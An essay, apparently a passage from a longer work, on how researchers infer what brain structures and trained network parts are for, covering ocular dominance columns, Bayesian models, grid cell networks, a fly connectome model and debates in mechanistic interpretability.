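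Fodor also suggested that small changes in an ape's brain could have produced a very different mind without selection for each new ability. Pinker replied that such changes might make a brain more intricate, but would hardly ever make it better at choosing a mate or avoiding poison. The chemical signals that guide growing nerve fibres do not respond to how well the resulting circuit works, whereas selection does. This is a strong argument against luck, but it leaves out learning, which also shapes a brain according to how well it works, within one lifetime. Learning can suit a circuit to a task that no ancestor performed, as it does with the circuits people use for reading.

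### Stripes in the visual cortex

One candidate for a spandrel in neuroscience is the ocular dominance column. The macaque primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, has alternating stripes about 0.4 millimetres wide. Neurons in one stripe respond mostly to the left eye and neurons in the next mostly to the right. Neuroscientists call the stripes columns because the pattern runs through several layers of cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered them in the 1960s, and an early guess was that they help with depth vision. Each eye sees a nearby object from a slightly different angle, and keeping the two sets of signals apart might make them easier to compare.

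Horton and Adams (2005), in *The cortical column*, reviewed fifty years of research on various kinds of columns and came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". They already had a strong reason for doubt because, as *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes* (2021) recounts, they had found that some squirrel monkeys have columns like a macaque's and others have none. In one animal, part of the visual cortex had clear columns and the rest had no sign of them. Horton and Hocking (1996), in *Intrinsic Variability of Ocular Dominance Column Periodicity in Normal Macaque Monkeys*, mapped the complete pattern in six normal macaques and found that even their column spacing differed from one animal to another. By Seilacher's criterion, a by-product should vary in this way.

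The stripes could plausibly form without being for anything. Neighbouring cells in one eye tend to fire together. If a synapse grows stronger when its input and the receiving neuron fire together, inputs from the same eye reinforce one another and displace inputs from the other eye. Nearby neurons influence each other, so inputs from one eye come to dominate a whole patch, and inputs from the other eye dominate the patch next to it.

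In 1978, Martha Constantine-Paton and Margaret Law reported grafting a third eye onto frog embryos. Its fibres had to share a target with those of a normal eye, and the two sets separated into stripes. Frogs normally have no such stripes, because almost all the fibres from each eye go to the opposite side of the brain. No ancestor of these frogs had three eyes, so selection cannot have favoured stripes for any use they might have in a three-eyed frog.

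In mammals, too, the columns seem to depend on how much input each eye supplies. Takahata (2024), in *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species*, reports that albino rats, in which unusually few fibres reach the cortex on the same side as the eye, have no columns, while a mutant mouse with more of these fibres develops them. Competition between active inputs can't be the whole explanation, because some sorting begins before signals from the eyes could guide it. But the columns could be a by-product whether they come from competition or from a built-in chemical program.

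Arguments from absence have been less successful. Researchers have repeatedly reported that a species has no columns, and others have later found them using better methods.

| Animal | Earlier view | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Owl monkey | No columns | Columns, extending beyond the primary visual cortex |
| Marmoset | Columns only in the young | Columns in adults |
| Rat | No columns | Columns in pigmented strains |
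| Mouse | No columns | Small clusters |
| Squirrel monkey | Columns in some individuals | Still disputed |
| Tree shrew | Eyes separated by layer, not column | Confirmed |

The 2014 review *A simpler primate brain* still suggested that the weak eye preferences in adult marmosets might be "leftovers" of a partly random developmental process. The later findings remove one reason for thinking so, though they don't refute it.

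The newest result comes from mice. In *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025) recorded from the main input layer of the visual cortex in nine mice, with an average of 5,804 responsive neurons per mouse. They found two or three clusters per mouse, about 160 micrometres across, in which unusually many neurons preferred the eye on the same side as the recorded cortex. The clusters continued into the layers above and below. Scattered cells can look clustered by chance, so they also swapped the eye preferences of nearby pairs of neurons in the data. The clusters were weaker after this swap, which kept the large-scale layout but destroyed the fine pattern.

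Takahata thinks the rodent findings should revive the search for a function. Brown Norway rats, which are close to wild rats, have columns even though these interrupt the map of the visual field in a very small area of cortex. The columns may therefore bring some benefit that outweighs this disruption. The argument isn't strong, because columns would also be widespread if they were a by-product of the way all mammals wire their eyes to the cortex.

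One possible benefit of the stripes is shorter wiring. If neurons connect mostly with others that prefer the same eye, putting them side by side saves fibre. In 2000, Dmitri Chklovskii and Alexei Koulakov calculated that stripes use the least wire when the two eyes have equal shares of the neurons, and that patches become better when one eye's share falls below about 40 percent. As predicted, the stripes in macaques break up into patches towards the edge of the visual field, where one eye dominates. However, models in which inputs simply compete also change from stripes to patches when one eye supplies fewer inputs. Both hypotheses predict the pattern about equally well, so in the odds formula it hardly favours either.

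Removing the columns to see what the animal can no longer do would probably disrupt the map of the visual field as well, as Takahata points out. *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* suggests using natural differences between animals instead. Squirrel monkeys seem ideal, since one could test their depth vision and afterwards look for columns in each brain. The study usually cited against the depth hypothesis found that neurons in a squirrel monkey's visual cortex responded to differences between the two eyes' views. But the study included only one monkey, and nobody checked whether it had columns.

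So the columns may have no function, but nobody has shown this. Even if they are a by-product, the neurons in them still process what the eyes see, and only their arrangement into stripes would have no function.

The larger idea that columns are the basic building blocks of the whole cortex is also in doubt, for separate reasons. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) asks whether to retire it, partly because anatomists can't find the columns' edges. In one analysis of narrow "minicolumns", 90 percent of the synapses were with neurons more than 100 micrometres away.

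### Benefits too small for selection

Suppose that the columns do save a little wire. Selection might still have had nothing to do with them, because chance can overwhelm a small benefit. Kim makes this argument about neural codes in general, using a standard result from population genetics. If A is a slightly better version of a gene and a is the other version, then in the long run

P(A) / P(a) = m × e^(2Nₑs)

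Here m is the rate of mutation from a to A divided by the rate from A to a, s is the advantage of A, and Nₑ is the effective population size. Nₑ measures how strongly chance affects which genes reach the next generation, and is usually much smaller than the number of animals.

Suppose m is 1 and the saving in wire improves an animal's reproductive success by one part in a million. In a vertebrate with an Nₑ of 10,000, the exponent is 0.02 and the ratio is 1.02, so the better version is hardly more likely than the worse one. In an invertebrate with an Nₑ of a million, the ratio is about 7.4. In a bacterium with an Nₑ of 100 million, the better version is practically certain. Even a clearly useful mutation usually disappears by chance soon after it arises. Gould and Lewontin give its chance of spreading as about 2s, or one in 500 for an advantage of 0.1 percent.

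Kim's proposed example is the vertebrate eye, in which light must pass through layers of nerve cells before it reaches the receptors, and the optic nerve leaves a blind spot where it exits. The main eyes of spiders have neither problem. Neuroscientists have suggested that the vertebrate arrangement saves space, and Kim replies that nobody has shown the saving to be worth the blind spot. That reply is fair, but it isn't evidence that the layout arose by chance. Vertebrates and spiders differ in far more than population size, and an early step in the development of the eye may have made the layout impossible to reverse.

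Kim also concedes that efficient coding often succeeds, especially near the senses and muscles, where a wasteful code is most likely to affect survival, and that "it arose by chance" can be stretched to fit any result, just as "it must be optimal for something" can. The formula implies that an animal's survival doesn't guarantee that each detail of its brain is efficient, but it doesn't make efficient codes unlikely, since the advantage of a good code could be large.

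### Bayesian just-so stories

Psychologists had a similar dispute about models in which the mind combines evidence with prior expectations by the rules of probability. Suppose that a person expects most things to move slowly, so that expected speeds centre on zero with a spread of σₚ, and that the eyes measure a speed v with an error of spread σ. If both spreads follow the bell curve, the best estimate is

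estimated speed = v × σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ²)

Suppose v and σₚ are both 10. The estimate is 8 when the view is clear and σ is 5, but it falls to 5 in fog, when σ is 10. In 2002, Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson used a model of this kind to explain why low-contrast patterns often seem to move slowly, treating the illusion as a reasonable guess from poor evidence.

But in 2006 Peter Thompson, Kevin Brooks and Stephen Hammett reported that fast patterns can appear faster at low contrast. A modeller could accommodate that by changing the expected speeds or the errors, and the revised model would still describe an optimal observer. In "Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience" (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that this freedom makes almost any behaviour look optimal. Their title alludes to Rudyard Kipling's children's stories, such as the one about how the leopard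 got his spots. They also wrote that modellers rarely checked whether a simpler theory would predict the data as well, and that there was little evidence that neurons carry out Bayesian calculations.

Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied in the same year that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood what the models are for. They argued that probability theory is a framework for building models, which experiments test one at a time, and that using it does not commit anyone to the view that people are optimal at everything. They also complained that Bowers and Davis had not compared the framework with a specific alternative.

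Griffiths and his co-authors are right that a framework doesn't have to be refutable, but that makes it more important for each model to be refutable. A model is easier to refute if the expectations in it come from somewhere other than the behaviour it explains. Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum had used real records for this in 2006. For example, they asked people to predict how long a man of a given age would live, and calculated the best answers from the records. People's typical answers were close to the best ones. Laughlin had also used a separate source for the expectations in his work on the fly's eye.

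Even then, a simpler explanation was possible. In 2008, Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed that a crowd could give nearly the same typical answers if each person remembered only a few examples. The near-optimal average therefore didn't establish what any one person was doing. Bowers and Davis were right to demand comparison with simpler explanations, even for a study with independently measured expectations.

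### Putting a number on optimality

Wiktor Młynarski, Michal Hledík, Thomas Sokolowski and Gašper Tkačik suggested a way to make "optimal" a matter of degree in "Statistical Analysis and Optimality of Neural Systems" (2021). They describe a system by its parameters θ, such as the sensitivity of a cell, and let U(θ) score how well those parameters serve a proposed function. Before seeing any data, they give each θ a probability of

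P(θ | β) = exp(βU(θ)) / Z(β)

where Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0, the score makes no difference and all settings are equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best settings. Researchers can then ask which value of β makes their measurements most probable, instead of assuming in advance that the system is optimal.

Suppose a type of cell can have one of five sensitivities, and someone proposes that its function is to convey information about contrast. The middle sensitivity would do this best, but we measure ten cells and find two at each sensitivity.

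| Setting | Score U | Expected share if β = 0 | Expected share if β = 1 | Cells found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 7% | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 18% | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 18% | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 20% | 7% | 2 |

The scores of the ten cells add up to 8, and Z(β) is 2 + 2e^β + e^(2β), so the probability of these measurements is

P(data | β) = e^(8β) / Z(β)¹⁰

At β = 0 this is 1/5¹⁰. At β = 1 it is about 18 times smaller, and at β = 2 about 40,000 times smaller. It is largest at β = 0 because the cells' average score, 0.8, is exactly what equally likely settings would produce. A researcher who had reported only the two cells at setting 3 could have called them perfectly tuned.

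The answer depends on which settings were possible. Suppose that the cell could also have had five more extreme sensitivities, all with a score of 0. The same ten measurements would then favour β = 1 over β = 0 by about 3 to 1, because none of the measured cells would fall in the worst half of the range. But if development cannot produce those extreme cells, selection does not explain their absence. This is Gould and Lewontin's question about constraints again. We cannot answer it with the formula and have to find out which kinds of cell can develop.

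Even a high β would be ambiguous, because two functions can favour the same settings, and settings that suit a function now may have arisen for another reason. But Młynarski and colleagues' method lets researchers test a proposed function against data that could clearly count against it, and compare several scores on the same data. They demonstrated it on recordings from the visual cortex.

### Putting "no function" on the list

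Most of these objections don't refute functional inference. The list of hypotheses was too short in the bluebird stories, the shifting Bayesian expectations and the neglect of chance, as it was when the shopper forgot about cherries. The remedy is to add rows to the table, including one for "by-product of something else".

The hypothesis that a brain structure has no function also has to predict something. By itself it predicts very little, and failing to find a purpose is weak support for it, since the right purpose may not have occurred to anyone. "These stripes form wherever two sets of fibres compete for the same space" is a much better hypothesis, because it implies that a three-eyed frog should have them.

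Evidence can rule out a particular function, as Galton's sweat glands did. A squirrel monkey with excellent depth vision and no columns would show that depth vision doesn't require them. Columns might still save wire, or have helped an ancestor, but a supporter of either idea would have to say how much wire or which ancestor to give us reason to prefer it to the view that columns are a by-product.

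## Can training an artificial network show what a brain circuit is for?

A researcher can train one artificial network for a task, train another for a different task, and check whether a property of the brain appears in both. Nobody can do a similar experiment with evolution, for example by rerunning the evolution of monkeys without any need for depth vision to see whether stripes still form in their visual cortex. Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs defended using networks this way in "Using Artificial Neural Networks to Ask 'Why' Questions of Minds and Brains" (2023). If the property appears in networks trained for a particular task but not in other networks, the brain may well have it because it performs that task.

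### Which networks to compare

The method gives a way to estimate the middle ratio in the odds formula. If S is the property and F1 and F2 are two tasks, the researcher wants to know

P(S | trained for F1) / P(S | trained for F2)

A researcher can train many networks for each task and count how many develop the property seen in the brain circuit. Suppose 18 of 20 networks trained to recognise faces develop it, but only 2 of 20 trained to recognise objects do. The ratio of the two rates is 9, which favours face recognition as the circuit's function. If 18 of the object networks develop it too, the ratio is 1 and the result favours neither task.

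One necessary control is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and showed it faces and 15 other kinds of image. Some units still responded selectively to faces, so finding such a unit in a trained network doesn't by itself show that training produced it. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* found that architecture alone made a network somewhat similar to the human visual system, but the network's layers matched the order of the brain's visual areas only after training to categorise images.

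She also needs networks trained for a different task on the same images, because a network trained on a million faces might develop face units whatever its task. She should train several networks for each task from different random starting weights, since one could acquire the property by chance. She should also vary the choices that are not part of the hypothesis, such as the number of units and the format of the network's output. A seemingly minor choice of this kind caused most of the trouble over grid cells.

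### Separate systems for faces and objects

The human brain has regions that respond much more to faces than to other objects, and some people with brain damage can't recognise faces but can still recognise most objects. This separation could be an accident of evolution or a good way to perform both tasks. Dobs, Julio Martinez, Alexander Kell and Kanwisher tested the second possibility in "Brain-Like Functional Specialization Emerges Spontaneously in Deep Neural Networks" (2022).

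*A tale of two lexica* describes two networks with the same architecture, one trained to identify people from their faces and the other to categorise objects. Each performed worse on the other's task than the network trained for it. So features that are good for telling faces apart are not very good for telling a chair from a lamp, and vice versa. But a brain has to do both, and it might have developed features that serve both reasonably well.

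Dobs and her colleagues therefore trained another network on both tasks at once. Its layers consisted of filters, each of which detects one pattern anywhere in the image, and training could use any filter for either task. After training, they ranked the filters by how much the network's performance on each task depended on them. Removing the filters that mattered most for faces damaged face recognition far more than object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects did the opposite. The network had largely separated the two tasks, although its training objective did not reward separation.

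This is good evidence that separation helps with the two tasks, at least in networks of this kind. It is weaker evidence that faces are special, because the team also found separation, to varying degrees, for other visual categories. The result also doesn't explain why face cells in the brain lie together in patches. The filters in a layer of the network have no spatial arrangement, so the network could separate the tasks without clustering anything. One possible explanation for the patches is that clustering shortens the wiring between cells, as theorists have proposed for the stripes in the visual cortex.

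Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images, without telling it which images contain faces. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that networks trained this way also develop face-selective units, and that silencing these units impairs recognition most for the categories that activate them most. The correlation between activation and the change in recognition was −0.61. The units therefore have a causal role in recognising faces, but training kept them because they helped the network tell images apart in general.

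If training to recognise faces and training to distinguish images both produce face-selective units, the presence of those units does not favour the first explanation over the second. The separation of the tasks in Dobs's network is a more specific result, but a researcher using it as evidence for a face-recognition task would still have to show that contrastive networks separate the tasks less.

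### A fly's wiring with and without its task

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a network in which each unit corresponds to a particular neuron, unlike the units in the face networks. Its wiring comes from connectome data on 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, repeated across 721 columns that each cover one small part of the visual field. The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

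The connectome supplied the number of synapses between cells, and Lappalainen and colleagues used data on gene activity, and some guesses, to decide whether each connection excites or inhibits. But they didn't know how strong a single synapse is or how quickly each type of cell reacts, so they set

connection strength = scale × sign × number of synapses

and let training adjust the scale. There was one scale for each of 604 pairs of connected cell types. Training also chose a reaction time and a resting voltage for each type. (They counted one large, divided cell type twice, which makes 65.) Training therefore had to find only 604 + 2 × 65 = 734 numbers. If any neuron could have connected to any other with any strength, it would have had to find about 2.2 billion.

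Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model to estimate motion in clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film. A small additional network computed the estimate from the modelled neurons' activity at each instant. Detecting motion requires comparing one instant with another, which this network couldn't do, so the modelled neurons had to detect it. The training used no recordings from a fly's brain.

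They trained 50 such models, focused on the ten that performed the task best, and compared the neurons in those models with real ones described in 26 earlier studies. Experiments had already shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to brightening or darkening, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also predicted that T4 and T5 cells respond to motion in one direction, while the cells that send them input do not.

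Lappalainen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with less information. In one version, they kept the wiring but gave the neurons random parameters instead of training them. In others, they kept the task but withheld some of the wiring, which was then learned during training.

| What the model had | Brightening or darkening | Whether T4 and T5 prefer a direction | Which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
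| Wiring and task | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Wiring, no task | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Task, connections and signs, no synapse counts | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
| Task, but only which cell types connect | Poor | Poor | Poor |

This is close to the comparison that the microprocessor experiment lacked, between analysis with and without a known function. The task added nothing to the predictions about brightening and darkening, because anyone can work those out from which connections excite and which inhibit. For example, the light receptors inhibit a cell called L1, and L1 inhibits one called Mi1, so Mi1 becomes more active when the light gets brighter.

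Direction is different because it depends on timing, which the wiring diagram doesn't show. A T4 cell receives fast excitation from the middle of its patch of the visual field and slower inhibition from one side. An edge moving towards that side excites the cell before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving the other way triggers the inhibition first, so it arrives in time to cancel the excitation. The model learned the necessary delays when it was trained on a motion task. Knowing what the circuit is for therefore did make some of its parts understandable, but only when the model also had the detailed wiring.

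The wiring and the task together still allowed more than one solution. T4c cells in a real fly prefer upward motion. In the 50 models, they preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and no direction in the rest. The average task errors for these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct models did best, but their error was less than half a percent below that of the downward models. In the downward models, two cell types that feed T4c had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. An experimenter who measured T4c in a fly could therefore rule out these models and also determine the preferences of the two input types.

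Lappalainen and colleagues also tested the method on a case where they knew the right answer. They trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and let each one stand in for a brain. For each, they trained a second network on the same task with the same connections, but without using the first network's connection strengths. When 10 percent of the possible connections existed, the activity of corresponding units in the two networks had a correlation of 0.85. When 80 percent existed, the correlation fell to 0.38. Adding rough measurements of connection strength raised it above 0.9 in both cases. The result for sparse networks is encouraging because real circuits are sparsely connected.

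The fly model is less helpful for discovering an unknown function. Neuroscientists had already studied motion detection in these cells for decades, and Lappalainen and colleagues compared training for motion with no training, not with training for a different task. If models with the same wiring had been trained to recognise shapes and had predicted the responses of T4 and T5 just as well, the result would be little evidence that these cells are for detecting motion. That seems unlikely, but other cells in the model may well serve other purposes. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) uses wiring alone to predict that six cell types in the same part of the fly's brain detect the orientation of lines and edges and help the fly to see form. Three of them belong to a group called TmY. The motion-trained models predicted that several TmY types detect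 motion, so recordings from these cells would be a useful test of both approaches.

### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places as a rat crosses a room, and these places form a regular triangular grid across the floor. The cells come in a handful of groups called modules. Cells in the same module have the same pattern, shifted relative to one another, and the spacing of the pattern differs between modules.

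Most researchers think grid cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements, as the ring in the fly's brain does for heading. The shifted patterns suit this task because the same rule works everywhere in the room. If one grid cell in a module is active and the rat takes a step north, the cell that should fire next is the one whose pattern lies one step further north. Cells with scattered firing places and no regular pattern would not allow such a simple rule.

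In 2018, two teams trained networks to track their own position. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei found units that fired in grid patterns, though often square ones. Andrea Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal grids in a larger network. This looked like a striking success for the method because neither network had been trained specifically to produce grids. Ben Sorscher and his collaborators doubted Banino's hexagons, which they found hard to distinguish from smoothed random noise, but supported the general idea. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, they reported that position-tracking networks develop hexagonal grids if their units cannot have negative firing rates, and that these networks fit neural recordings better than hand-designed models.

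In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete reported training more than 11,000 networks on path integration while varying the architecture and other settings. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like a grid. This count was generous, since a single unit with a high enough score qualified a network.

Whether the networks developed grids depended mostly on how they had to output position. Grids did not appear in networks that output coordinates, or in networks that output position through artificial place cells, each of which fires most at one spot and less with distance from it. Grids appeared when the artificial place cells also had a ring of inhibition around that spot, which real place cells lack.

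We can see why the ring matters by writing down the response of one of these artificial cells at a distance d from its preferred spot:

f(d) = a × exp(−d²/2σ²) − b × exp(−d²/2s²σ²)

The first term is the central bump, with width σ, and the second is the inhibition, which is s times as wide. Any pattern on a floor is a sum of waves of different lengths. The strength of the waves with frequency k in this response is proportional to

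a × exp(−σ²k²/2) − b × s² × exp(−s²σ²k²/2)

If s is 2 and b is a quarter of a, the two terms cancel for very long waves, and both are tiny for very short ones. The strongest waves are then about 6.5σ long, so representing that one length should help a network produce these responses. Without inhibition, b is 0 and the longest waves are the strongest, so no particular spacing is favored.

Once one wavelength dominates, the requirement that firing rates not be negative favours a hexagonal pattern. Three equal waves crossing at 60 degrees add up to a hexagonal pattern with peaks of 3 and troughs of −1.5, while two waves at right angles make a square pattern with peaks of 2 and troughs of −2. The hexagonal pattern therefore needs less added activity per wave than the square one to become non-negative.

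The formula also explains a discrepancy that Schaeffer and his co-authors found. The papers by Sorscher's group described the bump and the inhibition as equally high, which would make b equal to a. The longest waves then dominate again, and networks trained this way did not produce grids. The published code instead scaled the two terms to have the same total, which for s = 2 makes b about a quarter of a. The grid spacing also grew with σ, which the programmer chooses, so the spacing was not a prediction about the brain. Almost every network developed only one module.

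Sorscher and his collaborators replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their theory had already specified which networks should develop grids. Grids appeared where the theory predicted them, and the theory did not apply to many of the networks that failed to develop them. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it narrows the claim. The networks now show only that path integration leads to grids when the outputs have a certain form. Using this result to explain grid cells in the brain therefore requires evidence that the brain's outputs have that form.

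The critics argued this point in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023). In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, a workshop paper from the same year, they concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in the trained networks.

Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like units in networks trained for tasks unrelated to space, and took this as a sign that grids are a generally useful code. But if networks trained for other tasks also develop grids, finding grids in a path-integrating network is weaker evidence about what they are for. Some of these units may also be no more grid-like than smoothed noise, as in Banino's network.

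### What later models added

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, reviewed this work and found more agreement than the quarrel suggests. They ask what kind of code is best under various requirements. Some models need only represent position well with limited activity, while others must also be able to update the code after a movement. The models also differ in how they score a code. A linear score keeps rewarding a network for separating two positions that it already separates well, while a nonlinear score stops doing so and rewards it for separating positions it still confuses. When neurons are scarce, the best codes are:

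| Score | No path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several scattered firing places | Several grid modules |

This comparison improves on the original because it changes one requirement at a time. Models without path integration can produce hexagons if their scoring favours one wavelength, as the ring of inhibition does. But their grids point in different directions, often 30 degrees apart, whereas the grids of real cells in a module line up. Adding path integration lines them up. Alignment is a handicap if the only goal is to represent position efficiently, because if one cell responds identically at two places, so does every other cell in its module. The alignment within modules is therefore much better evidence for path integration than the hexagons are.

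Dorrell and Whittington are not neutral, since their own earlier model is one of only two that they know of that produce several aligned modules without having them built in. The other came from Schaeffer and colleagues, the critics of 2022, who adopted the same nonlinear score and trained networks that do develop grid cells, but with requirements that they stated openly. The theory has also made predictions that it was not built to produce. One is that neighbouring modules should be rotated slightly relative to each other, and recordings show this rotation, including some that Christine Lykken and colleagues reported in 2025.

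However, when researchers examined how ordinary trained recurrent networks tracked position, they found that the networks relied on band cells, which fire in stripes, and could path-integrate without the grid cells. Tianhao Chu and colleagues explained in 2025 that the network splits two-dimensional movement into two one-dimensional problems, solves each with a ring of band cells, and then combines the bands into the grids that its outputs require. In a rat, grid cells instead seem to pass activity to cells that respond to both position and direction, which pass it on to grid cells with shifted patterns. The networks therefore reproduced the grid firing pattern by a different mechanism.

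The case that grid cells serve path integration never depended on these networks. In 2018 Mariana Gil and colleagues disrupted grid cells in mice while leaving other cells that respond to location intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. The networks were meant to explain why the brain uses grids for this task rather than some other code. Schaeffer and his co-authors doubted that path-integrating networks would have led anyone to predict grid cells if experimenters hadn't already discovered them. By contrast, theorists did predict the turning neurons in the fly's ring.

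### Do hard tasks leave fewer solutions?

If a task has many solutions, there is little reason to expect a network and a brain to arrive at the same one. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argued in 2024 that this is less of a problem for hard tasks. Almost any network can distinguish a black image from a white one, but far fewer can recognise thousands of objects from any angle. According to their contravariance principle, the harder a task is for networks of a given size, the fewer solutions it has and the more alike they are.

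Cao and Yamins stated the principle informally. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned it into theorems. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear formula converts one network's activity there into the other's. Strong alignment means that individual units match one to one, apart from a change of scale. Weak alignment looks much easier to achieve, but they prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, then in the earlier one

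share of units that match ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of them that a network of the same general design can use to do the task. If the layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80, at least 80 percent must match.

The proof depends on the rule each unit applies to its input. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero has a bend in its response where its input crosses zero. A linear formula can stretch or mix responses, but it can't remove a bend. If linear formulas relate the two networks' responses both before and after the units apply this rule, the bends must occur for the same inputs, so the units must correspond. Yamins and Nayebi also show that for networks with no unnecessary units, weak alignment at the last layer implies weak alignment at every earlier layer. They conclude that some convergence between brains and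 artificial networks is probably inevitable.

This conclusion goes well beyond the theorems, which apply to networks that are already aligned somewhere and have few or no spare units. Nobody knows whether a brain meets either condition. But m gives "hard" a definition that doesn't depend on whether networks converge. Without such a definition, a defender could call a task hard whenever two networks agree and easy whenever they don't.

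The fly model fits the principle fairly well. When sparse wiring left fewer ways to read handwritten digits, the simulated networks agreed more closely. Models that detected motion better also had more realistic T4 and T5 cells (correlation 0.60). However, the connectome provided most of the constraint. Models trained on the task with only a rough outline of the wiring made poor predictions, so detecting motion was not hard enough by itself to lead models to the fly's solution.

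Path integration seems easy in this sense, since thousands of networks learned it without grids. Grids became the best solution only under further constraints, including a shortage of neurons. With plenty of neurons, place cells are best whether or not the network has to path-integrate. This is roughly what the principle predicts, but the band cells show that a network can have grids like the brain's and still update them differently.

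The principle alone does not support the inference that Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs recommend. Under the principle, networks with the same hard task should be alike, but the inference requires that networks that are alike have the same task. Face-selective units also appear in networks trained to tell any two images apart, and hexagons appear in networks that only have to represent position. To choose between two such tasks, a researcher needs a property on which their solutions differ, as olive-pitters and cherry-pitters differ in the width of the ring. The alignment of grid cells within a module is such a property, but nobody has yet found one as clear for face cells.

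## Should the analysis of a trained network start from a guess at what its parts are for?

Neuroscientists use trained networks to study brains, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to explain the networks themselves. Like the shopper in the antique shop, these researchers can examine the parts first or start with a guess about what the parts are for.

In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defined the field as matching a network's low-level parts to parts of an algorithm that people can understand, "then working upward to build an overall understanding". A commenter agreed that researchers must identify the parts but doubted that they could work upward from them. The commenter asked how anyone given a catalogued pile of a Gothic cathedral's stone blocks, wooden beams, metal hinges and coloured glass would conclude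 that the building had flying buttresses to support its roof. The commenter then retold Pinker's story of the olive-pitter.

A researcher with a trained network is like someone studying an intact cathedral rather than a pile of stones. She can see that a half-arch leans against the wall at the height where the vault pushes outward. But to see why that matters, she has to ask what keeps the walls from falling over, and she needs to know something about forces. Jonas and Kording also had a complete microprocessor, and they still couldn't identify its adders by analyzing its transistors.

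### Two routes into a network

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers divide a network into parts, propose a role for each part, and test the proposals. If a test fails, they change either the role or the way they divided the network. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a concept that the network might use, such as whether a text is in French, and look for parts that correspond to it. They often use a probe, which is a simple formula trained to read the concept from the network's activity.

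Researchers guess at functions in both approaches, but at different times. In the concept-based approach, the guess also determines where they look and what they can find.

It is hard to divide a network into parts. Sharkey and colleagues report that the most obvious candidates, single units and attention heads, often respond to several unrelated things. Some representations may also extend over several layers. Researchers therefore often use sparse dictionary learning, which describes the network's activity at any moment as a combination of a few features from a very large set. A computer can find these features without anyone specifying what they should represent, but a person still has to work out what each one means.

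The best argument for starting with the parts is that networks often solve problems in ways nobody would guess. Sharkey and colleagues mention image networks that recognised elephants by their skin texture, and others that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone who searched one of the fish networks for a fish-shape detector might have found one and never noticed that the network also relied on fingers.

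In 2025 some researchers argued for putting less effort into explaining networks part by part. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability", compared large networks to other complex systems whose behaviour nobody can explain briefly in terms of their smallest parts. They recommended starting with broad patterns of activity that accompany a property such as honesty. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" that they had stopped treating complete reverse engineering as their main goal. They proposed choosing a practical problem, measuring progress on it, and trying the simplest method first.

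Hendrycks and Hiscott's proposal is about which level to study, while Nanda's team focused mainly on how to tell whether the work is useful. Neither argument shows that a guess about a part's function is a good place to start. A broad pattern that accompanies honesty could have some other function, just as a small circuit could.

### Testing a proposed role

However a researcher arrives at a proposed role, she has to test it, and she can start by checking which inputs activate the part. One participant in the 2023 dialogue was sceptical of the label "French neuron", which others used for a unit that was active on French text. The unit might do something more specific that comes up only in French. Several other units responded to French, and they were probably not all doing the same job. Showing that the unit is inactive on German text wouldn't answer this objection.

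An ablation tests whether the network depends on a part by replacing the part's activity with zero, its average, or its value on an unrelated input. Any of these replacements can put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use, so some of the damage may come from the method rather than from losing the part. One participant in the dialogue suggested that this could account for much of the error left over when researchers test their explanations, and another asked why they shouldn't conclude instead that the explanations were wrong.

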